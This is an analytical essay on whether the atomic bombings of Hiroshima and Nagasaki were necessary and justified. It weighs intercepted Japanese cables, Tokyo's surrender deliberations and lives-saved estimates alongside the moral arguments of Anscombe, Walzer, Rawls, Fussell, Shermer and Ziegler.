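American intelligence had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables since 1940 under the code name Magic. On 12 July 1945 it read a message from the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, to Naotake Sato, his ambassador in Moscow. Togo wrote that the emperor wanted peace and wished to send Prince Fumimaro Konoe as his envoy to ask for Soviet help. Neither Togo nor Sato knew that Stalin had already promised the Allies to attack Japan.

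The later messages make it hard to accept these cables as proof, as Alperovitz does, that Truman's advisers knew Japan would give in if the Allies softened their terms. On 17 July Togo told Sato that Japan was not seeking "anything like unconditional surrender". Sato replied that Japan must accept defeat and that it was "meaningless to prove one's devotion" to the emperor by wrecking the state. He advised accepting unconditional surrender with one exception, the preservation of the imperial house. Togo refused, answering that the whole country would fight on for as long as the enemy demanded unconditional surrender.

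Sato had proposed to Togo almost exactly the terms that critics of the bombings say Japan would have accepted, and Togo rejected them. He may have felt unable to take a softer line in an official cable, as Burr suggests.

The cables show a government that wanted to stop fighting but could not agree on terms. American Heritage goes too far in the other direction when it concludes from them that Togo's ministry was trying to keep Japan's political system and its pre-war empire intact. On 2 August Togo was still telling Sato that it was "difficult to decide on concrete peace conditions" at home. Sato complained repeatedly that he had nothing definite to offer the Russians, and warned that if the government and the military kept delaying, "all Japan will be reduced to ashes".

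American officials had further reasons for doubt. On 8 July an Allied intelligence committee had predicted that Japan would try to use Moscow as a mediator and put out peace feelers to divide its enemies. Four days later Togo seemed to be doing just that. The Ultra intercepts contained no sign that the Japanese army, which had the final say, was thinking of surrender.

### A promise to keep the emperor

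Grew, the acting Secretary of State, had spent ten years in Tokyo as ambassador and thought a promise about the throne was essential. On 13 June he told Truman that failing to give one would prolong the war and "cost a large number of human lives". Stimson and McCloy agreed. McCloy, who was helping to draft the Potsdam Declaration, wrote that such a promise might cause trouble at home, but that those who knew Japan best saw "very little likelihood of acceptance" without it. Supporters of the promise also argued that only an order from the emperor would make Japanese forces lay down their arms.

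Byrnes opposed the promise, and so did Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, who sent Byrnes his objections during the Potsdam conference. Two assistant secretaries, Dean Acheson and Archibald MacLeish, argued against Grew at a State Department meeting on 7 July. Some opponents feared that a new generation of militarists would rally around the throne. Lincoln thought any wording that seemed to invite negotiation might prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace. Years of propaganda had also taught Americans to see Hirohito as a war criminal like Hitler.

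Truman said several times that he did not mind keeping the emperor, but he would not be the first to propose it. The Potsdam Declaration promised only that the occupation would end once the Japanese had freely chosen a "peaceful and responsible" government. Suzuki, the prime minister, apparently told reporters that Japan could only ignore it, though Togo told Sato that the government was studying it carefully.

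Herbert Bix, Hirohito's biographer, thinks Japan's leaders would "probably not" have surrendered even if the Potsdam Declaration had protected the throne. Their behaviour in August supports his view. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, three of the six men who directed the war were still demanding three concessions in addition to the throne's protection.

*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) makes a better case for an offer that combined a promise to let the emperor stay with Stalin's signature. Japan had put off answering the declaration because it hoped Moscow would mediate, and Stalin's name on the document would have ended that hope. Hasegawa believes the war might then have ended sooner, possibly without the atomic bombs. Truman and Churchill did not ask Stalin to sign. A promise alone would probably have failed in July, but Truman had little to lose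 by trying it, since he let the emperor stay in the end.

### Waiting for the Soviet attack

Stalin had told Truman to expect the Soviet attack in mid-August. Truman would have had to delay the first bomb by a few weeks at most to see what effect the attack had.

Truman's advisers did not know whether a Soviet attack would be enough to end the war. In June Lincoln called the end of the war "unpredictable", and guessed that it might take Soviet entry combined with an American landing or the imminent threat of one. On 23 July Stimson asked Marshall, at Truman's request, whether the United States still needed the Russians. Marshall was not sure, but Stimson privately believed that the bomb would be enough.

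Japan's generals depended on Soviet neutrality more than the Americans realised. They needed it for their plan to mass their forces at the landing beaches, inflict terrible losses and then bargain for better terms. In early July the army's general staff judged a Soviet attack unlikely in 1945, though it urged vigilance in August and September. Later that month one colonel warned that an attack might come as early as 10 August. Another dismissed this, saying Stalin was "not so stupid" as to act hastily, and his view prevailed. The army in Manchuria had sent so many of its men and weapons home that one general who had served there thought it little more than a shell.

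Hasegawa concludes that Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before 1 November, and that the bombs alone would not have done so. His claim about Soviet entry is plausible, but his claim about the bombs is harder to defend, because the United States expected to have more than ten bombs by the end of November and nobody knows how Japan would have responded to a third or a fourth.

A longer war could also have given the Soviet Union a larger share of Japan. The Red Army intended to seize the northern half of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Frank, who disagrees with Hasegawa on most of these questions, rated its chances as "very good".

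### Blockade and bombing

The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. Herbert Feis, who wrote the first scholarly study based on extensive archival research, agreed in 1961. According to Walker, Feis still thought Truman was justified in using the bomb, because American leaders sincerely expected it to save "probably tens of thousands" of American lives.

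American Heritage objects that Robert Newman and other historians have shown that the Survey "cooked" its findings to reach this result. It adds that evidence gathered after the war cannot show what Truman could have known. This second point is a good one for judging Truman, but it has no bearing on whether Japan would have surrendered.

Testimony from Tokyo gives some reason to doubt the Survey's timetable. Suzuki told American interrogators in December 1945 that before Hiroshima the Supreme War Council, the six men who directed the war, had not believed that air attack alone could defeat Japan. The fire raids had already killed more civilians than the Hiroshima bomb would, but the council still had not accepted the Allied terms.

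Continuing the blockade and the raids would also have killed a great many people. By Hasegawa's figures, incendiary bombing killed more than 10,000 Japanese in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima. The blockade worked largely by cutting off food, and civilians went hungry long before the army did. Someone who objects to the atomic bombs because they killed civilians cannot easily recommend this alternative.

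### Tokyo, 6 to 14 August

Japan's cabinet met on the afternoon of 7 August. Togo reported the American broadcasts saying that the bomb was atomic and that more would follow unless Japan surrendered. General Korechika Anami, the army minister, insisted on waiting until investigators had visited Hiroshima. By one account Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms, though he does not mention this in his memoirs. The ministers sent a team to the city and agreed to protest through the Red Cross that the weapon broke international law. After the meeting Togo cabled Sato that the situation was becoming "more and more pressing" and told him to get an answer from the Soviets immediately.

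On 8 August Togo saw the emperor, who told him that the new weapon made it "less and less possible to continue the war" and that he should end it as soon as he could. Suzuki tried to convene the Supreme War Council, but some of its military members had other engagements, so he scheduled the meeting for the next morning. In Moscow that afternoon, Sato met the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, expecting a reply about Prince Konoe, but Molotov gave him a declaration of war. The news reached Tokyo before dawn on 9 August.

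The council met on the morning of 9 August and split three to three. Suzuki, Togo and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, would accept the Potsdam terms if the Allies preserved the imperial house. Anami and the two chiefs of staff, General Yoshijiro Umezu and Admiral Soemu Toyoda, also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. News of the Nagasaki bombing arrived during the argument, but neither side changed its position.

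The cabinet, which could act only unanimously, could not agree either. A group of officials and courtiers who wanted peace then persuaded a hesitant Hirohito to step in. Late that night the leaders gathered in the palace bomb shelter, where Anami hinted that surrender might bring civil war. Hirohito chose the offer to surrender with one condition. But its final wording, which came from an extreme nationalist, Kiichiro Hiranuma, protected the emperor's "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler. This went much further than preserving the dynasty, and Washington would not agree to it. The American reply placed the emperor's authority under the Allied Supreme Commander and left the emperor's future vague.

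The argument then resumed. Umezu and Toyoda warned Hirohito that acceptance would make Japan virtually a "slave nation". At the cabinet meeting on 13 August, Suzuki said he saw a "dim hope in the dark" of keeping the emperor. When Anami asked for more time, Suzuki refused, saying that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said. The next morning Hirohito told his ministers and commanders to accept. That night army officers tried to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender broadcast. They failed, and Anami killed himself.

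### What changed their minds

Frank and the Japanese historian Sadao Asada give Hiroshima more weight than the Soviet attack. Asada argues that the bomb was the greater shock because it struck Japan itself and nobody expected it, whereas the army had foreseen a Soviet invasion of Manchuria. Frank calls Soviet entry "significant but not decisive", partly because the army had already written Manchuria off. Hasegawa wrote his essay largely to answer them.

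The best evidence for the bomb's influence is what Hirohito told Togo on 8 August, because he said it before the Soviet Union entered the war. Asada takes it as a decision to accept the Potsdam terms. Hasegawa points out that the emperor also spoke of "bargaining" for better conditions, and that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet government. Hasegawa is right that Hirohito had not yet accepted anything. But Hirohito gave the bomb as his reason for hurrying, and Hasegawa allows that it may have made the emperor more anxious for peace.

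The evidence about Suzuki is less consistent. Asada says that the prime minister made up his mind on the night of 8 August, relying on memoirs that Suzuki's cabinet secretary published in 1973. But the secretary's 1964 memoirs give a different order of events, and Suzuki's biography says that only the invasion of Manchuria finally convinced him. Frank prefers Suzuki's own, much earlier testimony from December 1945. Suzuki said then that the council had counted on fighting a decisive battle at the beaches, until the atomic bomb meant that the Americans no longer needed to land. Hasegawa replies that Japanese nouns do not distinguish singular from plural, so Suzuki probably meant both bombs. Even if he did, he was still saying that atomic weapons had ruined Japan's strategy.

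Hasegawa's strongest evidence concerns the army. Torashiro Kawabe, its deputy chief of staff, wrote in his diary on 7 August that reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. On 9 August he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that his judgment had been wrong. Toyoda later testified that Soviet entry did more than the bombs to hasten surrender. Frank distrusts such statements because the officers made them years afterwards. Hasegawa asks what they stood to gain by telling American interrogators something unwelcome. Kawabe described the Soviet attack as the greater shock, but said he could not give a definite answer about whether it or the bombs had been more decisive.

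Bix thinks that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war together convinced Hirohito and his court that fighting on could destroy the imperial house. He also blames the emperor for delaying surrender for months in the hope of one last victory. Hasegawa agrees that Hirohito acted mainly to save the throne. He argues that Japan's leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more of their people and worried about the destruction of cities mostly because it might start a revolt.

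Yonai made a similar remark on 12 August that writers often quote only in part. *Götterdämmerung in Japan* (Shermer, 2026), a defence of the bombings, quotes him calling the bombs and Soviet entry "gifts from the gods", and presents this as agreement with Stimson that the bombs ended the war. In Hasegawa's longer version, Yonai added that neither was his reason for wanting peace. He said that he feared unrest at home, and that the two disasters let the government surrender without admitting this fear.

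The bombs and the Soviet attack seem to have influenced Japan's decision to surrender in different ways. Soviet entry ended the hope of mediation and made every further week of war dangerous for the throne. The bombs suggested that the Americans might never invade, which would deny the army the battle it wanted on the beaches. Because both happened within three days, nobody can say with confidence what either would have done alone. Hasegawa's ranking of the two causes fits the council's actions somewhat better than Frank's does, though he concedes that the Soviet attack's influence on the emperor is hard to document. The popular belief that the bombs ended the war by themselves has the least support.

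### Whether Nagasaki was necessary

Scott published *Empire of Ashes*, a history of the last four months of the war, in August 2026. In his essay on Nagasaki, published six days later, he argues that the second bomb was decisive. Japan's leaders, he writes, regarded Hiroshima as terrible but isolated, and assumed that the Americans had at most a few such weapons. They could still hope to inflict losses so heavy during an invasion that the Americans would offer better terms. Nagasaki "shattered that illusion", because Japan could no longer tell whether the Americans had two bombs or twenty, and they might never need to invade.

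Some of the testimony supports the first part of this argument. Kawabe, who knew something about atomic physics, recalled thinking that even the Americans could not make many such bombs. Toyoda doubted that they could drop them often. Maddox, too, thinks the second attack was necessary because hardliners would otherwise have explained the first one away.

Scott emphasises that the Supreme War Council did not meet in the days after Hiroshima. When it met on the morning of 9 August, its members knew that the Soviet Union had attacked but had not yet heard about Nagasaki, so the second bomb cannot have brought them together. It did not change any votes either. Scott himself says that the council remained divided three against three afterwards. Anami told his colleagues that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he kept arguing for his four conditions.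 So did Toyoda, even though Nagasaki should have removed his doubts about the American supply of bombs.

If Nagasaki mattered, it must have done so through Hirohito, who intervened that night. Nobody can rule this out. But the day before the attack, he had already told Togo to end the war quickly. The official history of Japan's Imperial General Headquarters found no record that treated the effect of the second bomb seriously. Even Asada, who thinks the atomic bomb was decisive, calls the attack on Nagasaki "unnecessary to induce Japan to surrender", though he allows that it probably had "confirmatory effects". Bernstein and Sherwin believe that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough. Scott's case that Nagasaki was decisive is therefore weak, although it might have been stronger if the Soviet Union had stayed out of the war for another week.

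Many American historians judge the second bomb more harshly than the first. In a survey reported in Lindsay's *The Bombing of Nagasaki* (2026), members of a society for historians of American foreign relations ranked Nagasaki as the tenth-worst foreign policy decision in the country's history and Hiroshima as the fifteenth. One common criticism of the Nagasaki bombing is that the three days between the bombings gave Japan too little time to find out what had happened at Hiroshima and respond.

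### How much time the bombs had to save

Defenders of the bombings often say that the bombs saved more lives than they took, counting Asian and Japanese lives as well as American ones. For that to be true, the bombs must have shortened the war by more than a certain number of months, which is the number of people they killed divided by the number who would have died in each further month of war.

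Nobody counted deaths across Asia month by month in 1945, so any monthly rate is a guess. Newman, who defended the bombings, thought it plausible that more than 250,000 people a month, most of them Asian, would have died if the war had continued. His figure can serve as the high estimate, and an assumed 100,000 a month as the low one. The table uses low and high estimates of the combined death toll in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

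| Killed by the two bombs | At 100,000 deaths a month | At 250,000 deaths a month |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 1.1 months | 0.44 months, or about 13 days |
| 210,000 | 2.1 months | 0.84 months, or about 25 days |

If Japan would otherwise have fought on until 1 November, the bombs shortened the war by about 2.6 months and reduced total deaths on every line of the table. But if the Soviet attack alone would have brought surrender by the end of August, the bombs shortened the war by only 17 days. They then reduced total deaths only if the lowest bombing toll and the highest monthly death rate are both correct. Whether the bombs reduced total deaths depends mostly on when Japan would have surrendered without them, which Frank and Hasegawa disagree about.

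The answer also depends on whose deaths are counted. Just before Hiroshima, incendiary raids were killing about 27,000 Japanese civilians a month. If those were the only deaths that surrender prevented, the bombs would have had to shorten the war by between four and nearly eight months to save as many people as they killed. Most of the deaths in Newman's estimate were outside Japan, in places that Japan had invaded. Some of those people were dying of hunger and disease, which did not stop on the day Japan surrendered, so ending the war a month sooner would have saved fewer people than were dying each month.

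This calculation cannot settle whether saving lives elsewhere justifies killing civilians, since it counts every death alike and ignores who caused it.

The calculation also treats the two attacks as one. Nagasaki killed between 40,000 and 70,000 people, so at these rates the second bomb had to end the war between five days and three weeks sooner to save as many lives as it took. If Hasegawa is right that Japan would have made the same decision without it, the second bomb did not shorten the war, and even a very high monthly death rate would not offset the deaths it caused.

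## The moral arguments for and against the bombings

People can agree on the history of the bombings and still disagree about whether they were right. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1956) called them murder, though she accepted that they had probably saved a great many lives. The American critic Paul Fussell (1981) defended them in *Thank God for the Atom Bomb* while calling them "a vast historical tragedy". They disagreed about noncombatant immunity, the principle that nobody may deliberately attack people who take no part in the fighting. Opponents of the bombings think this principle made them wrong whatever they achieved. Defenders think it did not protect the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or that something else outweighed it.

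### Anscombe's charge of murder

Oxford University decided in 1956 to give Truman an honorary degree, over the protests of Anscombe, who taught there. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, describes murder as one of the central concerns of her philosophy. Her argument against Truman runs as follows:

1. To choose to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder.
2. A very large number of the people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were innocent.
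3. The Americans chose to kill them as a means of making Japan surrender.
4. The bombings were therefore murder, whatever good came of them.

Anscombe used "innocent" to mean "not harming" rather than "free of blame". She held that enemies may kill a blameless conscript, even in his sleep, because his role is to fight, but that he becomes innocent again if he surrenders. Workers who supply the army with weapons are legitimate targets, but a farmer whose wheat might feed the troops is not. She rejected pacifism, which she thought did harm by teaching people that all killing in war is evil, so that those who fight anyway see no point in setting limits.

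Some Americans denied that the Japanese were innocent in this sense. Fussell quotes an air force intelligence officer who declared in July 1945, "There are no civilians in Japan." The Japanese government had announced that it was calling up women aged 17 to 40 to resist an invasion, and many families made weapon parts at home. Many adults might therefore not count as innocent by Anscombe's standard, but children still would.

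The word "always" in Anscombe's principle is harder to defend. She reports being asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million. She mocked the question without answering it directly, though her principle commits her to refusing. Many people who share her horror at Hiroshima think refusing would be wrong if enough lives were at stake.

Her better response was to ask how the Americans came to face such a choice. She agreed that the bombs had probably saved lives "given the conditions", but argued that the Allies had created those conditions themselves. She called their insistence on unconditional surrender "the root of all evil" because it committed them to an unlimited aim that only ferocious methods could achieve.

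This part of her case depends on history, and it is weaker. She believed that only loyalty to the emperor had kept Japan from accepting the Potsdam Declaration, but Togo's cables and the deadlock of 9 August suggest that there were other obstacles. The demand for unconditional surrender was also more limited than she thought, since Truman had announced on 8 May 1945 that it did not mean exterminating or enslaving the Japanese people. But her charge of murder does not depend on this history. If its premises are true, the bombings were murder even if Japan would otherwise have fought on for years.

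### Whether the deaths were a side effect

Anyone who forbids attacks on civilians has to explain why an army may bomb an arms factory when it knows that people living nearby will die. The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed in the Middle Ages. It permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- The act is legitimate in itself, as an attack on a military target is in war.
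- Its direct effect is acceptable, such as the destruction of military supplies.
- The person acting aims only at the good effect, and the bad effect is neither the goal nor a means to it.
- The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thought this too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that attackers must also try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some danger to themselves to do so. One of his examples is the raid on the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for German atomic research. Britain sent Norwegian commandos rather than bombers because a ground raid was less likely to hurt civilians. By Walzer's account, 34 men died in a failed first attempt.

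Hiroshima contained military targets, including an army headquarters. According to Fussell, the two bombs killed 10,000 soldiers. The doctrine of double effect might have excused the Americans if they had wanted only to destroy the headquarters, had done what they could to spare the people around it, and civilians had died because they lived nearby.

The attack fails on the question of means because both the Target Committee and the Interim Committee relied on damage to the surrounding city, including workers' houses, for the bomb's effect. The historian Peter Kuznick points out that the planners aimed at the civilian part of Hiroshima. He also quotes Admiral Leahy's 1949 complaint that the attackers had "killed as many women and children as they could". Leahy's accusation goes beyond the evidence, since no known document shows the planners trying to maximise the deaths of women and children.

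A defender could argue that the planners needed to destroy a city but did not need anyone to die. If everyone in Hiroshima had left the night before, the ruins might have shocked Tokyo just as much. But the planners had decided against giving the inhabitants a specific warning. Fussell claims that American planes dropped 720,000 leaflets on the city two days before the bombing, urging people to leave, which is hard to reconcile with that decision. Anscombe anticipated the defender's argument. She wrote that when attackers can reach what they want only by targeting something that includes large numbers of innocent people, "you cannot very well say they died by accident".

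An attack aimed at a city centre could satisfy the doctrine of double effect only if its purpose was to destroy a military target there and the attackers tried to spare the people nearby. At Hiroshima, the crew aimed at a bridge to destroy the city around it, and destroying the military headquarters there was an additional benefit.

If Truman believed that the target was a military base, as Wellerstein suspects, he did not intend to kill civilians, although the men who made the plan did. Anscombe's argument would still leave him open to blame. She wrote that even when the target is military, "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder", and there is no record that Truman asked what kind of place Hiroshima was.

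### Walzer on supreme emergency

Walzer, unlike Anscombe, allowed an exception to noncombatant immunity. He thought that in a "supreme emergency" a government may attack civilians if nothing else can prevent a disaster. The danger must be imminent and extreme, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. Walzer thought that Britain faced such a danger from Nazi Germany between 1940 and 1942, when bombers were its only means of striking back. Even then, he thought, its leaders had to accept that they were committing a crime.

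The United States faced no such danger in August 1945. It was going to win, and only the speed of victory and the losses it would involve were in doubt. Current's *bombs justice and historical humility* (2023) summarises Walzer's view of Japan by then as "beaten". Walzer added that the Americans themselves were threatening to carry out most of the slaughter the bombs were supposed to prevent, by invading Japan or burning more cities, and that they could have avoided it by changing their aims. He concluded that they owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation" before using the bomb.

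Some philosophers think Walzer's exception undermines his rule. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, describes critics who find the exception inconsistent with Walzer's attacks on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Lund defends the exception as tightly limited. The dispute makes little difference for Hiroshima, because if Walzer was wrong to allow an exception, the ban on attacking civilians is absolute and the bombings were still wrong.

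*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the further difficulty of whether an enemy could claim the same exception. Japan, whose cities were burning, could have claimed it in 1945 more plausibly than the United States. Walzer could reply that Japan's leaders had the power to end the danger by surrendering.

The weakest part of Walzer's case is his claim that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than Germany's, so the Allies needed only to defeat them, not overthrow them. Japan's occupation of much of Asia killed enormous numbers of civilians. An offer that ended the fighting but left the same generals in charge might have been bad for Japan's neighbours.

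### Rawls on what a statesman owes the enemy

The American political philosopher John Rawls had served as an infantryman in the Pacific. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, an essay for the magazine *Dissent*, he judged both the atomic bombing and the earlier fire raids "very great wrongs" (Rawls, 1995). He argued that a decent democracy goes to war to secure a just and lasting peace, especially with its present enemy. On his account, it must therefore distinguish the enemy's leaders, who are responsible for the war, from soldiers and civilians, who mostly are not. It may attack soldiers because it has no other way to defend itself, but it must respect the human rights of civilians and may attack them directly only in an extreme crisis.

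Rawls accepted that Britain had faced such a crisis early in the war, but argued that the United States never did in its war with Japan. He allowed calculations about shortening the war or saving lives only within these limits. He thought an invasion was unnecessary by August 1945, but added that "whether that is true or not makes no difference".

Rawls added an ideal of statesmanship to Walzer's argument. He wrote that a politician looks to the next election and a statesman to the next generation, and that a democracy's conduct in war should show the enemy people what kind of peace to expect. In Rawls's view, Truman failed to meet this ideal because he did not try to negotiate before taking such a drastic step. Rawls also denied that a statesman could refuse to negotiate on the ground that talks might reduce the shock of a later attack. The Interim Committee had cited the same loss of shock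 as one of its objections to a demonstration.

Rawls argued that Japanese civilians were immune from attack partly because Japan was not a democracy, so its people had not chosen the war. This reasoning seems to imply that voters in a democracy have a weaker claim to protection, and that Japan would have had a better excuse for bombing San Francisco than the United States had for bombing Hiroshima. Rawls avoided that conclusion only because he also held that civilians have rights simply as human beings.

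His worry about the peace also looks weaker in hindsight. The United States and Japan became close allies, and Kuznick, who has taught summer courses in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, finds it "stunning" how little open anti-Americanism he meets in Japanese discussions of the bombings. Truman had promised the Japanese people that they would not become slaves, as Rawls said a statesman should. The bombings did not prevent a lasting peace, although this does not show that they were right.

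### The least-evil argument

Stimson's defence, that the bomb was the "least abhorrent choice", has three premises: every course open to the United States would have killed large numbers of people, the atomic attacks killed fewer than the others would have, and a leader may choose the least terrible option when all are terrible. Miscamble's claim that Truman had no viable alternative supports the first two. But Miscamble is a priest, and he shares with Anscombe a Catholic tradition that forbids doing evil so that good may come. A defence on his terms therefore needs more than a comparison of death tolls.

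The argument is strongest against critics who would have relied on a blockade. Crisis Magazine's *Cruel Dilemma*, a defence of the bombings written for their fortieth anniversary, calls a blockade indiscriminate because it too would have harmed civilians.

But the argument works only if it considers every option. In National Review (2005), Ramesh Ponnuru replied to Mark Steyn, who thought full surrender was worth the bombs because it made a democratic Japan possible. Ponnuru accepted that someone could reasonably hold this view, but he thought the argument "looks rather weaker" once a negotiated surrender is included among the options. A defender then has to show that remaking Japan's government was worth the lives of the people killed in the two cities, which is much harder than showing that the bombs killed fewer people than an invasion would have.

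Michael Shermer restated the defence of the bombings in *The Moral Case for Dropping the Atomic Bombs*, published in August 2026 in *Skeptic*, the magazine he founded. He grounds morality in the survival and flourishing of sentient beings, and calls the bombings "the least immoral act by the criteria of lives saved" rather than moral. He assumes that an invasion would have killed at least 250,000 Americans and, by a ratio he attributes to MacArthur, 22 Japanese for every American. That gives 5.5 million Japanese deaths, against 200,000 to 300,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

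Shermer's starting figure for American deaths is more than six times the 40,000 that the planning committee forecast in June. At the same ratio of Japanese to American deaths, the committee's forecast would imply 880,000 Japanese deaths, still far more than the bombs caused. His conclusion therefore holds even with a much lower casualty estimate. A stronger objection is that the invasion might never have taken place.

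Klaus Ziegler made that objection in Skeptic's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki, and an Article of Faith About the Dropping of Atomic Bombs*. He separated three claims that defenders tend to treat as one: that the bombs contributed to the surrender, that more people would have died without them, and that the attacks were therefore justified. He accused Shermer of weighing people who died against people who might have died, and of treating one possible future as certain.

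Ziegler argued that the numbers would not justify the attacks even if they were certain. He imagined terrorists holding fifty children in a kindergarten and preparing to set off a bomb from there that would kill a thousand soldiers. Destroying the school would save a net 950 lives, but few people would think that this settled whether it was right. He then asked readers to imagine Stalin destroying two German cities, killing 200,000 people, to save half a million Soviet soldiers and a million Germans.

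The Stalin example is better than the kindergarten one. It works against anyone who would condemn Stalin but excuse Truman, though it does not refute someone who would excuse both. The kindergarten is less like Hiroshima, because sparing the school leads to no other children's deaths, whereas a longer war would have killed many. Ziegler also suggests that Shermer passed off a moral principle as mere arithmetic. This is a little unfair, since Shermer stated his principle, though he did little to defend it.

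Shermer replied on 2 September that he stood by all three claims. He emphasised how long Japan's leaders held out, and suggested that people should ask why those leaders let the war go on. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks peace was easy to obtain in July. But the stubbornness of six men in Tokyo supports only his claims about what ended the war and how many would otherwise have died. It is irrelevant to whether the United States could rightly kill people in Hiroshima to change those men's minds.

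### The soldiers who would have invaded

In August 1945 Fussell was a 21-year-old lieutenant leading a rifle platoon. Wounds from Europe had left him 40 per cent disabled, but the Army was going to send him to invade Honshu. When he and his men heard about the bombs, they "cried with relief and joy".

In his essay, Fussell argues that people who have faced an enemy in combat understand something about the choice that others cannot, and that "the farther from the scene of horror the easier the talk". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had spent part of the war in a government office that controlled prices, had said that the bombs shortened the war by two or three weeks at most. Fussell replied that Allied casualties were running at more than 7,000 a week, so those extra weeks would have meant 14,000 to 21,000 more men killed and wounded.

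Some of Fussell's details are wrong. Three of the ships he lists as lost in the days after Nagasaki had sunk in June and July. But these errors don't undermine his main point. Some people would have died because of a delay that looks short to a historian, and a critic who recommends waiting should be willing to say so.

Fussell's account of his experience shows what the bombs spared soldiers like him, but not that the people of Hiroshima had to die for it. Fussell knew that they had experiences of their own, and he described survivors' drawings of burned and dying people at some length. Not every veteran agreed with him. The philosopher J. Glenn Gray, who had served in army intelligence in Europe, wrote that many American soldiers felt ashamed of the bombings. Fussell dismissed this as the view of a man who had worked miles behind the front, but he could not have said the same of Rawls. Fussell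 reprinted an exchange with Walzer in the same book as his essay, and the reviewer Geoff Wisner thought that Walzer had made "mincemeat" of Fussell.

A related argument, which does not depend on anyone's experience, is that a president who conscripts men and sends them into battle has a special duty not to waste their lives and owes no such duty to the enemy's population. On this view, Truman was entitled to give more weight to an American soldier's life than to a Japanese civilian's. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, from the same *Dissent* symposium, Takaki recalled a fellow scholar saying that he would have dropped the bomb "to save even one American life".

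Most people accept that leaders have special duties to those they command. These duties limit what a president may ask of his own troops, but it is much less clear that they permit him to kill outsiders for the troops' benefit. Parents may spend their money on their own child rather than a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to save their own. Walzer's account of double effect supports this doubt, since it requires soldiers to accept some danger to spare civilians.

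The hardest question for critics of the bombings is why an American conscript's life should have counted for less than a Hiroshima clerk's, when neither had chosen the war. Their best answer is that the two lives counted equally, but that exposing the conscript to terrible danger in an invasion is morally different from deliberately killing the clerk to spare the conscript that danger.

### People under Japanese occupation

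Many recent defenders of the bombings also count the people Japan was killing elsewhere. *The Enduring Strategic and Moral Debates Over Dropping the Atomic Bombs* (Dolitsky, 2025) includes Chinese lives among those the bombs saved. In Vietnam, famine under Japanese control killed between one and two million people. In the Dutch East Indies, the Japanese sent about 270,000 forced labourers to other islands and territories, and only 52,000 had returned to Java by the end of the war. Fussell cites a Japanese field marshal's order to kill all Allied prisoners if the Allies invaded Japan's main islands.

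This is the best argument for the bombings because it avoids two of the critics' main objections. The people counted in it were mostly civilians, so it does not rest on killing civilians to save soldiers. Japan was endangering them, so Walzer cannot object that the Americans were only averting a slaughter of their own making.

Kuznick objects that concern for other Asians played little, if any, part in the wartime calculations of Truman and his advisers. If so, Truman deserves little credit for saving them, but an act can be justified by reasons the person did not have in mind. A better objection is that the people of Hiroshima were not running the occupation. Killing them could help the occupation's victims only by pressuring the government in Tokyo, so the argument still depends on the premise that a state may kill some innocent people to save others. It also depends on whether the bombs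 hastened the surrender enough to matter, which is uncertain.

### Effects on later wars

Some people defend the bombings on the grounds that the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has kept governments from using nuclear weapons ever since. Walzer, in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, thought this might well be true, and called it Truman's "moral luck", meaning that an act can look better or worse because of results the person neither intended nor controlled. But he did not find it very comforting for Americans, because the most likely places for a first nuclear attack after 1945 were Korea and Vietnam, and the United States was the country most likely to make one. The defence therefore implies that if Americans had not done wrong in the 1940s, they would probably have done it in the 1950s or 1960s.

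Kuznick charges that Truman recklessly put all human life at risk. Stimson had warned Truman in April that the weapon might destroy civilisation, and Oppenheimer told the Interim Committee on 31 May that bombs thousands of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb might be possible within three years. But much of this danger came from the bomb's existence, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. Kuznick's charge is more convincing as a criticism of how little thought Truman gave to the danger than as proof that sparing Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have prevented it.

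### The comparison with firebombing

Defenders of the bombings also cite the earlier fire raids. Fussell asked why anyone should have felt ashamed of killing civilians in August 1945, when the Allies had been doing it for years in Germany and Japan. Shermer argues that if the atomic bombs had not ended the war, LeMay's bombers would have kept burning cities and killed at least as many people.

Fussell's point may reduce individuals' blame, since it is hard to recognise that something is wrong when everyone around you has accepted it. But it does not justify either kind of attack. The critics' standard already existed during the war. Anscombe and Rawls both recall that in 1939 Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians. In 1945 Stimson himself was disturbed by the "complacency, the indifference, and the silence" with which Americans had greeted the mass bombing of cities.

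Shermer's point has a different weakness. The United States controlled the fire raids as well as the atomic bombs, and a person cannot excuse one killing by saying that he would otherwise have committed two. Ziegler similarly objects that if the only alternatives were different ways of killing civilians, that shows how normal such methods had become, not that any of them was legitimate.

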